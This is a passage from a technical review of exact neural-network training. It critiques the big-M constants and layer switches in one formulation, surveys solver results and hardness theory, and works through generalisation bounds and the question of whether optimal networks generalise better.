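The layer switches cause another problem. When a layer is off, its weights, biases and activations are all zero. The output layer receives only the activations of the last hidden layer, so if that layer is off, every example gets the same prediction. The model also requires all later layers to be off whenever an earlier one is, so removing any layer removes the last one. The results table lists zero neurons in the third hidden layer for all three data sets. If those runs had used the model as printed, their accuracy would have been the share of the most common class. Iris has three equally common species, so its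 accuracy would have been far below 96.7%.

The big-M constants are also doubtful. For each layer, Ataei and colleagues solved a relaxation and took the smallest and largest sums in its solution as z_min and z_max. Valid limits must cover the sums of every network that might be optimal, and the sums in one relaxed solution may not. If the limits had been −0.1 and 0.3 in the fertiliser problem, the program would have excluded the perfect network, whose sums are −0.6, 0.2 and 0.8. The solver could then have closed the optimality gap and certified a worse network. Besides, if the relaxation included the constraint 0 ≤ z, it could not have produced the negative z_min that the paper's method requires.

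Limits that follow from the permitted ranges of the inputs and weights, like the 5.6 in the fertiliser problem, are safer because they cover all cases. *Scalable Mixed-Integer Optimization with Neural Constraints via Dual Decomposition* (2025) uses such interval bounds for networks that are already trained. Even with the weights fixed, the solving time grows very rapidly for deep networks.

The test accuracies suggest that the code differs from the printed model, perhaps by connecting the output to the last layer kept. If so, the printed proof that the program represents the network does not apply to the program that produced the results, and a reader would need the code to know what the reported gaps bound.

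### How far exact training has come

Toro Icarte and colleagues generated 300 training problems from MNIST, with 10 to 100 images each and zero, one or two hidden layers of 16 neurons, and gave each run two hours on one processor thread. Their mixed-integer solver proved optimality in 68 of the 300 problems when it minimised the number of nonzero weights, but in only 15 when it maximised the neurons' margins, the distance between each neuron's sum and its switching point.

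At least 42 of the 68 proofs must concern networks with no hidden layer. The program accepts only networks that classify every training image correctly, and the minimum-weight solver found such a network for only 26 of the 200 problems with hidden layers.

Constraint programming, a search method that tracks which values each variable can still take, was better at finding a fit. With no objective to optimise, it found one in 153 of the 200 problems, but it did not find and prove an optimum in any of the 300. Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore also combined the two methods. One combination fixes all the on/off settings of a network found by constraint programming and optimises only the weights. This removes the big-M constraints, but the best network may have different settings, so the result is proven optimal only among networks with those fixed settings.

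More recently, *Deep-ICE* (He, Miao and Little, 2025) used enumeration to minimise the number of misclassified examples. Given enough time, the algorithm always finds an optimum. On a graphics processor, it processed a problem with about 122 billion configurations in minutes. However, with N examples, D inputs and K hidden neurons, its worst-case running time grows like N to the power DK + 1. Doubling the number of examples multiplies that time by 32 with two inputs and two neurons, and by about two million with ten inputs and two neurons. For larger data sets, He and colleagues first shrink the data with a heuristic, and the resulting network has no certificate for the full data set.

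They also find the description and running-time analysis of Arora and colleagues' enumeration method so ambiguous that it looks to them more like a conjecture than a usable algorithm, and they see the lack of any implementation in eight years as a further sign. Their own method has the same basic limit, a running time whose exponent contains the number of inputs times the number of neurons.

Another way to find the optimum is to derive it mathematically. *Minimal-Norm Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Classification* (2026) does this for classifiers with one input and a skip connection, a direct link from the input to the output. With one input, the network's graph is a line with kinks, and the proofs use its slopes between the points where the correct class changes.

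For larger networks, recent work offers at most a bound on the distance from the optimum. Yeganegi and colleagues tested their method on a version of ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, that had to reproduce the outputs of another network. They set up the problem so that they knew its optimum, and their bounds were between 1.74 and 3.02 times the true distance. The network is much larger than any in the solver studies, but the test depends on squared loss and on procedures that cover every output direction examined. It checks how tight the bounds are and does not find an unknown optimum.

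### Sparse linear models

Certified optimisation has progressed much further with models that have no hidden layer. *GPU-friendly and Linearly Convergent First-order Methods for Certifying Optimal k-sparse GLMs* (Liu, Lodi and Shafiee, 2026) studies generalised linear models, which pass a weighted sum of the inputs through one fixed function, as in linear and logistic regression. The model may use at most k inputs, and the solver must find the best choice of inputs and weights.

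On artificial data with 16,000 inputs and 16,000 examples, their solver closed the gap in 72 seconds for linear regression and 281 seconds for logistic regression. On Dorothea, a drug-discovery data set with 89,989 inputs and 2,300 examples, it certified models with up to 25 inputs in 629 seconds or less. The hardest case was a data set of bank customers with 4,735 inputs. Certifying a model with nine inputs took 51 minutes, and for a model with ten, the solver reached its two-hour limit with a gap of 0.01%. All these proofs assume limits on the size of the weights and a fixed penalty on their squares.

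The Dorothea program has one binary variable per input, about 28 times the number of hidden activations in the largest programs of Toro Icarte and colleagues, so the number of binaries cannot explain the difference. In a linear model, every unknown weight multiplies a known number, and the problem that remains once the inputs have been chosen is convex. Each new example adds a binary variable for every hidden neuron in a network but none in a linear model. Ataei and colleagues count about 1.57 million binaries for a single convolutional layer with 20 filters and 28 × 28 outputs on 100 images.

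Liu and colleagues note that the usual big-M relaxation is often weak, which gives loose lower bounds and makes the solver examine more groups. They use a tighter relaxation that divides each squared weight by its binary variable. If the binary is 1/2 and the weight is 1, the penalty counts as 2 instead of 1, so the solver gains less by half-selecting an input. With 25 inputs, the solver examined only 167 groups on Dorothea. A relaxation this tight for a network's hidden layers would help exact training more than a faster computer would, but the products of unknown weights and activations make one hard to find.

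### Why training is hard in theory

Training even a single ReLU neuron is NP-hard, so a method that was fast on all such problems would give a fast method for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Few computer scientists believe that such a method exists. Huchette and colleagues cite Blum and Rivest's 1992 paper *Training a 3-node neural network is NP-complete*, whose network has the same shape as the XOR network. According to He and colleagues, Goel and colleagues proved in 2020 that training two-layer ReLU networks is NP-hard even when some network has zero training error.

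Two later papers cited by Huchette and colleagues place training in a class that is probably harder. Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021) show that training neural networks is complete for the existential theory of the reals (∃ℝ), meaning that it is as hard as any problem in that class. Bertschinger and colleagues (2024) show the same for fully connected networks. The typical problem in ∃ℝ is deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Training leads to such systems because the weights of successive layers are multiplied together.

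This result matters for the choice of formulation because deciding whether a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) has a solution is in NP. If someone could quickly rewrite every such training problem, exactly, as a MILP of moderate size, then ∃ℝ would be no harder than NP, which most researchers doubt. The published formulations make compromises such as discrete weights, threshold neurons and approximate products, and some compromise is therefore probably unavoidable in general. This obstacle does not apply to every class of network. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and one output, training becomes a convex problem once the enumeration method has the right pattern and signs.

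Hardness results describe the worst case as problems grow, so they are a poor guide to how hard any particular data set is. Choosing the best k inputs for a linear model is also NP-hard, yet Liu and colleagues solved a case with 89,989 inputs.

The proof for a single data set tends to be long. It consists of the whole tree of groups the solver discarded, with the bound for each, and the tree can grow exponentially with the number of binary variables.

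### Can the solver's arithmetic be trusted?

Most solvers compute with rounded decimals and accept small violations of the constraints. They typically count a binary variable as 0 if it is within 0.00001 of 0. This error can become large when a constraint multiplies the variable by a large M.

In the original three-plot example, suppose z_max = 100,000, z_min = −100,000, and w and b are both zero. The sum inside the neuron is then zero for every plot, and so is the true prediction. But the constraint a ≤ z_max δ allows an activation of 0.8 when δ = 0.000008, which the solver rounds to "off". The solver can therefore set the three activations to 0, 0.2 and 0.8, match every measurement and report zero training error, although the real network has an error of about 0.23. It can then stop without finding the network that does fit.

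Smaller constants reduce this danger. With z_max = 5.6, the limit that follows from weights between −2 and 2, the same tolerance allows an activation of at most 0.000056. Toro Icarte and colleagues used a Gurobi construct to specify directly what must hold when a binary is 0 or 1, so they did not have to choose M themselves. Their weights and pixel values are whole numbers, so anyone can recompute the finished network's sums on the training images without rounding.

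Recomputing the objective from the final weights is a sensible check for any network. Yeganegi and colleagues accept only the value of the complete network, recomputed under the original objective, as evidence. The check would immediately expose the false fit in the fertiliser example, but it cannot confirm the lower bound, which depends on all the groups that the solver discarded.

An unfinished calculation can also make the lower bound invalid. Many methods approach the minimum of a relaxation from above, so if they stop early, their value is too high. In the problem with four plots, suppose the incumbent has an error of 0.0272 and the relaxation for the group with the neuron on at 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5 units has a true minimum of 0.0237. If the method stops at 0.028, the solver discards the group, although it contains the optimal network with an error of 0.0258, and then certifies the wrong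 network. Liu and colleagues avoid this by taking their bounds from the dual problem, whose value approaches the same minimum from below. Stopping early then gives a weaker but still valid bound, apart from rounding errors.

Exact-arithmetic solvers avoid rounding errors by computing with fractions, but they take considerably longer. A proof log adds a record of every split and every bound, which a small separate program can check, so nobody has to trust the solver's much larger code. Existing tools are mostly for linear programs with integer variables and do not readily handle the products of unknowns in a ReLU network with real weights. They also check only the optimization problem as written. For example, the printed model of Ataei and colleagues includes the constraint 0 ≤ z. An exact solver with a complete log would enforce that constraint and correctly certify as optimal a network whose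 neurons all act linearly on the training data.

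## How an optimal training error bears on error on new data

The bounds below link training error to population error. They hold only if the training examples and the new ones are independent draws from the same source. "Error" here means the share of examples that a network misclassifies.

### From one network to a whole class

Suppose someone fixes a network before collecting any data. Its training error on n examples is then like the share of heads in n tosses of a biased coin, and its population error is the coin's true bias. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far apart the two are likely to be. The probability that the population error exceeds the training error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

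population error ≤ training error + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

A network's training error can be much lower than its population error because training uses the data to choose the network. Suppose separate fair coin tosses decide the correct classes of ten examples and the answers of 1,000 networks. Every network has a population error of 1/2. Each has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten examples right, but the chance that at least one does is about 62%. If one does, an exact solver would find it and correctly certify its training error of zero as optimal.

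The union bound deals with this. The probability that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. In a class H of |H| networks, the probability that any network's population error is more than ε above its training error is therefore at most |H|e^(−2nε²). Solving for ε again gives the finite-class bound:

population error ≤ training error + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

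With probability at least 1 − δ, this bound holds for every network in the class at once, including the one that training produces. *When Quantum Meets AI* (2026) derives the bound in the same way and notes that the penalty for choosing the best of |H| candidates grows only with the logarithm of |H|.

The term that the bound adds to training error is the same whether a network is a certified optimum, comes from gradient descent or has weights set by hand. A global optimum has the lowest training error in the class and therefore the lowest bound. But a network from gradient descent with a training error one percentage point higher has a bound only one percentage point higher.

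### The numbers for a small digit classifier

MNIST images have 28 × 28 pixels, so a network with 16 hidden neurons and ten outputs has 784 × 16 + 16 × 10 = 12,704 weights, excluding biases. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) counts Q^M networks when each of M parameters can take Q values. With ternary weights, there are 3^12,704 networks, a number whose natural logarithm is about 13,957. Counting networks that differ only in the order of their hidden neurons as one network would lower the logarithm by only about 31.

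If at most 50 weights may be nonzero, far fewer networks remain. Each is determined by which k of the 12,704 weights are nonzero and by their signs. The natural logarithm of the total number of such networks, for k from 0 to 50, is about 359. The table shows the added term for δ = 0.05.

| Networks the bound must cover | 100 examples | 1,000 examples | 60,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ternary networks | 8.4 | 2.6 | 0.34 |
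| At most 50 nonzero weights | 1.3 | 0.43 | 0.055 |
| One network fixed in advance | 0.12 | 0.039 | 0.005 |

With all 60,000 MNIST training images, limiting the network to 50 nonzero weights cuts the added term from 0.34 to 0.055, which improves the bound as long as the limit raises the lowest training error by less than about 0.29. With 100 images, the most that Toro Icarte and colleagues gave their solvers, the term exceeds 1 with or without the 50-weight limit. The bound is then useless, because no error rate can exceed 1. Even a limit of five nonzero weights would leave the term at about 0.49.

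The smaller term applies only if the limit on nonzero weights was set before training. If a solver searches all 3^12,704 ternary networks and the best one happens to have 48 nonzero weights, the term is still 0.34, because the solver chose from the full set.

Using the training data to choose the sparsity loosens the bound only slightly. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) gives a version of the bound that replaces ln|H| with ln(1/p(f)), where p(f) is network f's share of a total of 1. The shares must be fixed before anyone sees the training data. One can divide the total equally among the 12,705 possible numbers of nonzero weights, then divide each part equally among the networks with that number. This adds ln(12,705), or about 9.4, to the logarithm. For a network with 50 nonzero weights and 60,000 images, the term added to the training error rises from 0.055 to 0.056.

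### Zero training error

A network that makes no training mistakes gets a better bound. A fixed network with a population error above ε classifies n independent examples correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−nε). The union bound then gives, for every network in the class with zero training error,

population error ≤ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / n.

With 60,000 images, the limit on error on new data is 23% for the full ternary class and 0.6% for networks with at most 50 nonzero weights. With 100 images, it still exceeds 100% for both. A network with so few nonzero weights may not be able to classify all 60,000 images correctly. These limits depend on the low training error, but a solver's lower bound isn't needed to show that zero is the minimum, because error cannot be negative.

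Fitting every example can also be the wrong aim. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (Harel, Hoza and colleagues, 2024) studies threshold networks with weights of 0 or 1, trained on data in which a share q of the labels is wrong. The training rule picks the smallest network that reproduces every training label, including the wrong ones. Toro Icarte and colleagues use a solver for a similar problem, but they minimise the number of nonzero weights, whereas Harel and colleagues count all the connections in the architecture.

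If each label is wrong with probability q, independently of the input, the expected population error of the smallest network that fits the training set perfectly approaches 2q(1 − q) as the training set grows. With 10% wrong labels, this limit is 18%, which is much less than the 50% of random guessing but nearly twice the lowest possible error. A network that had learned the true rule would have that lowest error, 10%, because 10% of the new labels are also wrong.

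The network has to be large because it memorises the wrong labels. At this noise level, memorising them takes about 0.47 weights per training example, so the class of networks has to grow in proportion to the training set, and the bound never shrinks to zero. The theorem covers only networks with at least 16 layers and large training sets, which are far beyond what exact solvers can handle.

### What the certificate adds

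A certificate does contribute to a guarantee about how close the chosen network comes to the best one in its class. Suppose the training error and population error of every network in the class differ by at most ε, and the chosen network's training error is at most g above the lowest possible. Let the "best" network be the one with the lowest population error. Then:

- the chosen network's population error is at most ε above its training error;
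- its training error is at most g above the best network's training error;
- the best network's training error is at most ε above its population error.

Adding these up shows that the chosen network's population error is at most 2ε + g above that of the best network in the class. An exact solver can provide a value for g, but gradient descent cannot. For the class with at most 50 nonzero weights and 60,000 images, 2ε is about 0.11. (The bound must now hold in both directions, so ln(2/δ) replaces ln(1/δ), which barely changes the result.) If a solver could close the gap on a problem of that size, g would be zero.

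The last of the three steps can be tightened. The best network is unknown, but it does not depend on the training data, so Hoeffding's inequality for a single network is enough. This reduces the ε in that step from 0.055 to about 0.005, which puts the chosen network within about 0.06 + g of the best.

The same observation turns a solver's lower bound on training error into a lower bound on population error, even with little data. Suppose a solver proves that every network in a class misclassifies at least 30 of 100 training examples. Then the network with the lowest population error has a training error of at least 0.30. With probability at least 95%, its training error is at most 0.12 above its population error, so every network in the class has a population error of at least 0.18. Someone who needs an error of 10% then knows, at that level of confidence, that no amount of data or better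 training will get it from this class.

This argument does not depend on the size of the class, so it also holds for real-valued weights, as long as the class was fixed before anyone saw the data. Subtracting the ε for the whole class instead would give no useful bound with 100 examples, because that ε is above 1.

Gradient descent gives no lower bound on training error, so it cannot provide such a guarantee. A solver that stops early still can, because it has a lower bound even without a proven optimum. If its best network makes 34 training mistakes and its lower bound is 30, the guarantee is the same as before.

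The negative guarantee gives no information when some network in the class fits the training data perfectly, because the lower bound is then zero. It is therefore most informative for classes that are too small for their task, for example because the sparsity limit is too strict.

Both guarantees need a certificate for the error itself. The gaps of Ataei and colleagues do not provide one, since they are for squared error plus penalties. A better objective is the number of misclassified examples, with a fixed limit on sparsity, because the solver's gap and lower bound then apply directly to the error and the limit fixes the class of networks in advance. The enumeration algorithm of He and colleagues has an objective of this kind, with the number of hidden neurons fixed. Squared error also works if it has a known maximum, but ε must then be multiplied by that maximum.

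### A held-out test set

The network is fixed after training, so the bound for a single network applies to examples not used in training. With 95% confidence, the population error is at most about 0.04 above the test error on 1,000 such examples. This holds regardless of how many weights the network has, how sparse it is or whether it is optimal.

Choosing among several networks on the same test set requires the union bound again. Picking the best of 20 networks on those 1,000 examples raises the added term from 0.039 to 0.055.

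Hoeffding's inequality is also looser than it needs to be. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) instead uses the binomial distribution to calculate exactly the highest error rate compatible with the number of mistakes. For a network with no mistakes on 1,000 test examples, this lowers the limit from 3.9% to 0.3%.

Setting aside a test set normally leaves fewer examples for training. Exact training loses little this way, because the solver could not have used those examples anyway. A solver that trains on 100 MNIST training images leaves 59,900 for testing. The added term in the bound on new-data error is then 0.005, compared with 1.3 in the finite-class bound for networks with at most 50 nonzero weights.

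A test set and a certificate can also be combined to limit how much worse a network is than the best in its class. In the example with 30 mistakes on 100 training examples, suppose the certified network misclassifies 36% of 1,000 test examples. The test limits its population error to 0.40, and the certificate shows that no network in the class has a population error below 0.18, so the network is at most 0.22 worse than the best in its class. Both results are needed because the certificate puts no upper limit on this network's error, and the test doesn't show how much better other networks in the class could be. Each bound can fail with a probability of 5%, so the conclusion holds with at least 90% confidence.

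### Real-valued weights

With real-valued weights, a class contains infinitely many networks, and the finite-class bound becomes infinite. Computers store each weight with a limited number of bits, which makes the class finite, but the bound remains large. With 32 bits per weight, the added term for the network with 12,704 weights is about 1.5, even with 60,000 images.

The fertiliser problem shows that networks in such a class can have the same optimal training error but very different population errors. One network with two hidden neurons predicts max(0, x − 1) − max(0, x − 2). It fits the three original plots perfectly and matches the true effect everywhere, so its population error is zero. Another predicts max(0, x − 1) + 100 max(0, x − 2). It also fits the three plots perfectly, but its population squared error is about 6,800. A solver that minimises only the training error may return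 either network.

Lin, Wang and Zhou (2021), in *Generalization Performance of Empirical Risk Minimization on Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Nets*, prove that if a ReLU network's hidden layers are wide enough relative to the number of examples, infinitely many global optima predict very badly, even when the data contain no noise. To show this, they construct a network that fits every training point but is close to zero almost everywhere else. They also prove that infinitely many global optima predict almost as well as any network of that size could, if the true function is smooth and the network is large enough.

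In some very wide networks, a global optimum is also easier to reach. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) considers networks with one hidden layer and at least as many hidden neurons as training examples. If the loss is convex and an optimum exists, there is a path from any starting weights to a global optimum along which the training loss never rises. Gradient descent may not find that path. Still, a certificate of optimality adds little for this class, because many of its networks fit the data perfectly and their zero training error already shows that they are optimal.

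### VC, PAC-Bayes and compression bounds

Other bounds replace ln|H| with a measure that can stay finite when the class is infinite. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number of points that the class can sort into two groups in every possible way. A single threshold neuron with two inputs has a VC dimension of 3. It can produce all eight labellings of three points that do not lie on a line, but for any four points it misses at least one labelling, such as XOR when the points are the corners of a square.

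For ReLU networks of fixed depth with P parameters, *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* gives a VC bound with an added term of the order of √(P ln P / n), leaving out constants. If the constants were 1, the term would be about 1.4 for a two-class network with 12,704 parameters and 60,000 examples. Like the finite-class bound, a VC bound covers every network in the class, so it can supply the ε in the comparison with the best network. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes that such bounds can be valid but numerically loose for networks that fit their training data perfectly.

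PAC-Bayes bounds concern a network drawn at random from a distribution Q, which training may choose. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Before seeing the data, one fixes another distribution P, the prior. The bound used by Bazinet and colleagues limits the average population error under Q to the average training error plus

√((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)),

where KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q has moved from P. If P gives every network in a finite class the same probability and Q always returns the same network, the divergence is exactly ln|H|. The bound improves when training ends with a whole range of good networks that the prior already made fairly likely.

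Compression bounds give higher prior probability to networks with shorter descriptions. If a code fixed in advance can describe a network in b bits, about b ln 2 replaces ln|H| in the bound. Sparsity helps by shortening the description. A ternary network with 50 nonzero weights needs about 517 bits, or 65 bytes. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies this approach to language models, using a description that covers only the change that further training makes to an existing model. In summarizing the PAC-Bayes framework, the paper states that the bound depends only on the prior and the network's performance on the data, and that the procedure for selecting the network is "unconstrained". A certificate that the network is optimal therefore does not change its bound.

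Sample compression uses a different kind of short description: a few training examples from which a fixed training procedure can rebuild the network. The remaining examples then act almost like a test set, but the error bound is looser because it must account for the choice of which few to use. This suits exact solvers. Suppose one searches for the best 100 of 60,000 images to give to a solver. By the sample-compression theorem that Bazinet and colleagues use, the population error is, with 95% confidence, at most about 0.08 above the error on the other 59,900 images.

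Bazinet and colleagues tested several of these approaches on a convolutional network for MNIST and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Because the networks were too complex to bound directly, they trained a simpler surrogate for each, bounded the surrogate's error, and added a limit on how often it disagreed with the original. To measure disagreement, they needed only unlabelled images kept out of training. The table shows the resulting limits on the original networks' population error, at 99% confidence.

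| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured test error | 0.5% | 5.8% |
| Surrogate trained on a random subset | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Compressed surrogate | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| Sample compression (Pick-To-Learn) | 3.9% | 57.1% |
| PAC-Bayes surrogate | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Earlier bound based on dividing up the input space | 86.6% | 90.6% |

An older bound based on the size of the weights gave more than 300 million percent for MNIST, so the new results are a large improvement. But the best of them uses the images outside the random subset as a test set for the surrogate. The compressed and PAC-Bayes surrogates also benefited from separate data, because Bazinet and colleagues first trained them on part of the data and computed the bound on the rest. On CIFAR-10, the best compression bound came from a description so short that the further training improved the surrogate only slightly, if at all. For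 comparison, a network that makes 50 mistakes on 10,000 labelled test images has a population error of at most about 0.7%, with the same confidence.

A tight bound may also fail to explain why a network does well. In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) split compression bounds that were among the tightest available into the compressed network's training error and a complexity term, the divergence from the prior. The training error was large and closely followed the test error as the training set grew, while the divergence stayed almost flat for both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The bounds were therefore tight mainly because of the compressed network's errors. Zhang and Louis also tested a well-regarded PAC-Bayes measure, which gave nearly the same values for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a collection of clothing images, although the networks' test errors clearly differed.

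## Whether optimal networks generalise better than other networks

The bounds limit how badly a network can do on new data, but they do not show which of two networks will do better. That requires comparing them on a test set, and there is some reason to expect a globally optimal network to do worse. In a 2019 survey cited by Toro Icarte and colleagues, Gambella, Ghaddar and Naoum-Sawaya warn that networks with provably minimal training error are likely to overfit, meaning that they adapt to accidents of the training examples that new examples do not share. Among networks that capture the real pattern equally well, a solver that minimises training error will pick the one that best fits those accidents.

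The usual response is to give the solver a better objective. Among networks that fit every training example, Toro Icarte and colleagues choose the one with the fewest nonzero weights or the largest margins between the neurons' sums and their switching points. If training examples at 0 and 10 belong to different classes, any threshold between them separates the classes, and maximising the margin puts it at 5. With the largest margins, small changes to the inputs or weights are least likely to change the network's answer.

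### Training on a few images

Toro Icarte and colleagues tested both objectives on small samples of MNIST, with one to ten training images of each digit. Their networks have one output neuron per digit. A test image counts as correct only if the right output is on and the other nine are off, which happens for about one in 1,000 images with random weights. For comparison, they trained networks of the same shape with gradient descent, using four learning rates (which set the length of the steps) and five starting points. They reported results from the best learning rate for each problem, which favours gradient descent because nobody would know that rate in advance.

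The hybrid that fixes the on/off settings found by constraint programming was the best method overall when it optimised the margins. With two hidden layers and 100 training images, it classified up to 5,612 of 10,000 test images correctly, while gradient descent managed at most 1,563. In networks with hidden layers, the hybrid did better with 10 training images than gradient descent did with 100. But as the training sets grew, the solvers more often failed to find any fit within two hours. Toro Icarte and colleagues recommend gradient descent when data are plentiful.

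Overfitting does not explain gradient descent's weaker results here. Even its better version fitted all the training images in only about 51 of the 200 problems with hidden layers, and in none of those with two hidden layers and 100 images. Threshold neurons have a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent has to use a substitute slope. An ordinary ReLU network trained on the same images would probably have been a stronger baseline.

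The winning networks were not certified global optima either, because the hybrid searches only one pattern of on/off settings. Toro Icarte and colleagues also ran a version that started from the same network but could change the settings, so it could in principle reach the global optimum. Within the time limit, this version found smaller margins, and so a worse value of the objective, than the hybrid, which also had good test results.

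Toro Icarte and colleagues compared all pairs of networks that fitted the same training set perfectly. The network with the larger margin did better on the test images in over 85% of pairs, and the one with fewer nonzero weights did better in over 79%, where guessing would be right half the time. But the networks came from different methods, some of which ignored the margin, so many pairs probably differed a lot. We cannot tell from these figures whether closing the last few percent of an optimality gap, which often takes a solver most of its time, makes any difference on new data.

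Adding hidden layers did not generally improve the test results. Toro Icarte and colleagues suggest that the training sets may have been too small to need them, or that the solvers stopped too far from the optimum. If the second explanation is right, a faster solver would produce better networks. They had almost no certified optima for networks with hidden layers, so their experiment cannot show which explanation is right.

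### Removing the penalties

An experiment on four small tabular datasets tests the overfitting objection more directly. A mixed-integer solver trained networks with one hidden layer of up to eight threshold neurons, minimising the number of wrong outputs. The experiment tried every combination of three optional penalties, on the weights, the active neurons and the number of neurons kept. Each run trained on half of the data and tested on the other half, and the table shows average test accuracy over ten runs.

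| Penalties | Wine | Breast cancer | Ovarian cancer | Zoo animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 80% | 53% | 72% |
| Neurons only | 72% | 87% | 51% | 63% |
| Activations only | 75% | 79% | 54% | 74% |
| Weights only | 90% | 92% | 82% | 87% |
| All three | 84% | 91% | 91% | 91% |

Minimising training error alone gave an accuracy of 53% on the ovarian cancer data, which is little better than guessing because there are only two classes. The data have 4,000 measurements for each of about 200 patients.

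Every run without penalties finished within 12 minutes, well before the 200-minute limit, so the solver had proved those networks optimal. With all three penalties, every run on the wine and breast cancer data reached the limit without a proof, although the remaining optimality gap for wine was only about 0.1%. On these two datasets, the networks proved optimal were 7 and 11 percentage points less accurate on new data than the penalised networks, because they were optimal for a worse objective.

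The kind of sparsity matters too. The neuron penalty alone cut the networks to between one and three neurons but helped only on the breast cancer data. On the ovarian data, a single neuron still has 4,000 incoming weights, enough to fit any labels on about 100 training examples unless the examples happen to be linearly dependent. Penalising the weights removes most of this freedom. As printed, the weight penalty also restricts the weights to positive whole numbers, so some of the improvement may come from that restriction.

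Gradient descent can produce networks that generalise as well as the solver's. On one split of the ovarian data, an ordinary network with thousands of nonzero weights, trained by gradient descent, reached about 95% test accuracy, the same as a sparse network from the solver. On three sets of gene measurements, the solver's sparse networks scored 73%, 72% and 93%, while a heuristic that evolves sparse networks during training scored 82%, 75% and 94%. These sets have only 85 to 187 samples, so small differences mean little, but the results show no advantage for exact training over good heuristics.

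### Why optima with the same training error differ

A network that fits its training data perfectly can have any accuracy on new data. Suppose a class of networks can fit any labels on 200 given images, and the training set is 100 of those images with their correct labels. Some network in the class fits the correct labels on the training images and wrong labels on the other 100, so it has zero training error but gets every new image wrong. Another network in the class gets all 200 right. Both are global optima with the same certificate.

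Even small classes can have this much freedom. According to Harel and colleagues, a network with one hidden layer can fit any labels on N points in general position (with no special alignments) if its number of hidden neurons is proportional to N divided by the number of inputs. With 784 inputs, 16 hidden neurons could be enough for thousands of points. The number of points would be lower for MNIST images, because some of their pixels are always blank.

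The same network class can fit labels chosen by coin toss, in which case every global optimum has zero training error but is wrong on half of all new examples. The solver's certificate looks the same as it would for correct labels. Lin and colleagues' theorem on good and bad global optima extends this result from a finite set of images to the whole population.

Gradient descent usually finds a network that generalises well, and researchers disagree about why. The common explanation is implicit bias. Starting from small random weights and moving in short steps, gradient descent reaches some of the networks that fit the data much more easily than others, and the ones it reaches easily tend to be simple. An exact solver has no such bias, so any preference for simple networks has to come from its objective. The rival explanation, called the volume hypothesis, is that most of the weight settings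 that fit the data also generalise well. If so, any method that isn't biased towards networks that generalise poorly would probably find one that generalises well.

Guess and Check tests the volume hypothesis. It draws all the weights at random, checks whether the network fits the training data, and repeats until one does. This amounts to drawing a network at random from those that fit. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments with conflicting results. Chiang and colleagues found that networks from Guess and Check did about as well on new data as networks from gradient descent, and that they improved as they grew wider. Peleg and Hein objected that other factors had confounded those experiments. In their own experiments, networks from Guess and Check did worse than networks from gradient descent, and the gap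 grew with width, which helped only gradient descent. They also found that extra depth made both methods do worse, but they were cautious about this result because it contradicts most other evidence.

### Random draws in a simplified model

Alexander and colleagues studied this question using matrix factorisation, a model simple enough for proofs. The task is to recover an unknown matrix, or table of numbers, from too few measurements, each a weighted sum of the matrix's entries. The matrix has low rank, so its rows are all combinations of a few basic rows. The network's estimate is a product of several matrices. The number of matrices in the product is the network's depth, and the size of the inner ones is its width.

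Suppose a two-by-two table has 1 and 2 in its first row, and 2 and an unknown number in its second. If the table has rank one, the second row must be a multiple of the first, so the missing number is 4. Without the assumption of low rank, it could be any number. Whether a random draw recovers the 4 depends on how strongly the draw favours low rank.

Alexander and colleagues prove that, in the limit of infinite width, a random network that fits the measurements does no better on the rest of the table than a random network chosen without regard to them. Each entry of the product is a sum of many random terms, and as the width grows, the entries become independent normal random numbers. Knowing three of them then does not help predict the fourth. The theorem covers antisymmetric activation functions, for which changing the sign of the input changes only the sign of the output. For normally distributed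 weights, the remaining advantage of fitting the data shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width.

Increasing depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices is usually close to a table of rank one. If the true table also has rank one, a deep random network that fits the measurements is likely to be close to it everywhere. The probability of a bad result falls at least as fast as one over the depth. This second theorem needs stronger assumptions, including no activation function between the matrices, suitable measurements, and a rescaling of the random weights that the first theorem does not use.

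In experiments with 15 measurements of a table of 25 numbers, networks chosen at random from those that fit the measurements generalised worse as width increased and better as depth increased, as predicted. Gradient descent generalised well at all widths and depths, though less well with an activation function outside the theory. An earlier theorem guarantees good results for gradient descent with two matrices and small starting weights, at any width. Matrix factorisation is therefore a proven case in which the method of choosing among equally good fits determines the error on new data.

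An exact solver does not draw networks at random, so neither theorem predicts its result. If there are several optima, the one it returns depends on details such as the order in which it splits the combinations. In the wide case, only a small share of the networks that fit the training data generalise well, and a proof that a network's training error is minimal gives no reason to think it is one of them. An additional objective, such as low rank, could single out the right table.

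### Is the smallest fitting network the right one?

If a small network generated the correct labels, the smallest network that fits them generalises well, because few small networks could fit many examples by luck. However, the smallest network can fit a coincidence in the training data instead of the real pattern. In the earlier example, it used a single weight on an input that correlated with the answer only by chance.

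Wrong labels cause a more general problem. Harel and colleagues prove that if a share q of labels is wrong at random, the error of the smallest network that fits the training data approaches 2q(1 − q) on equally noisy new data. The network's error against the true rule approaches q, although a network that had learned the rule would make no mistakes.

Labels are often wrong for a reason. Smudged digits, for example, attract more mistakes than clear ones. If the errors may depend on the input in any way, the theorem gives only an upper limit,

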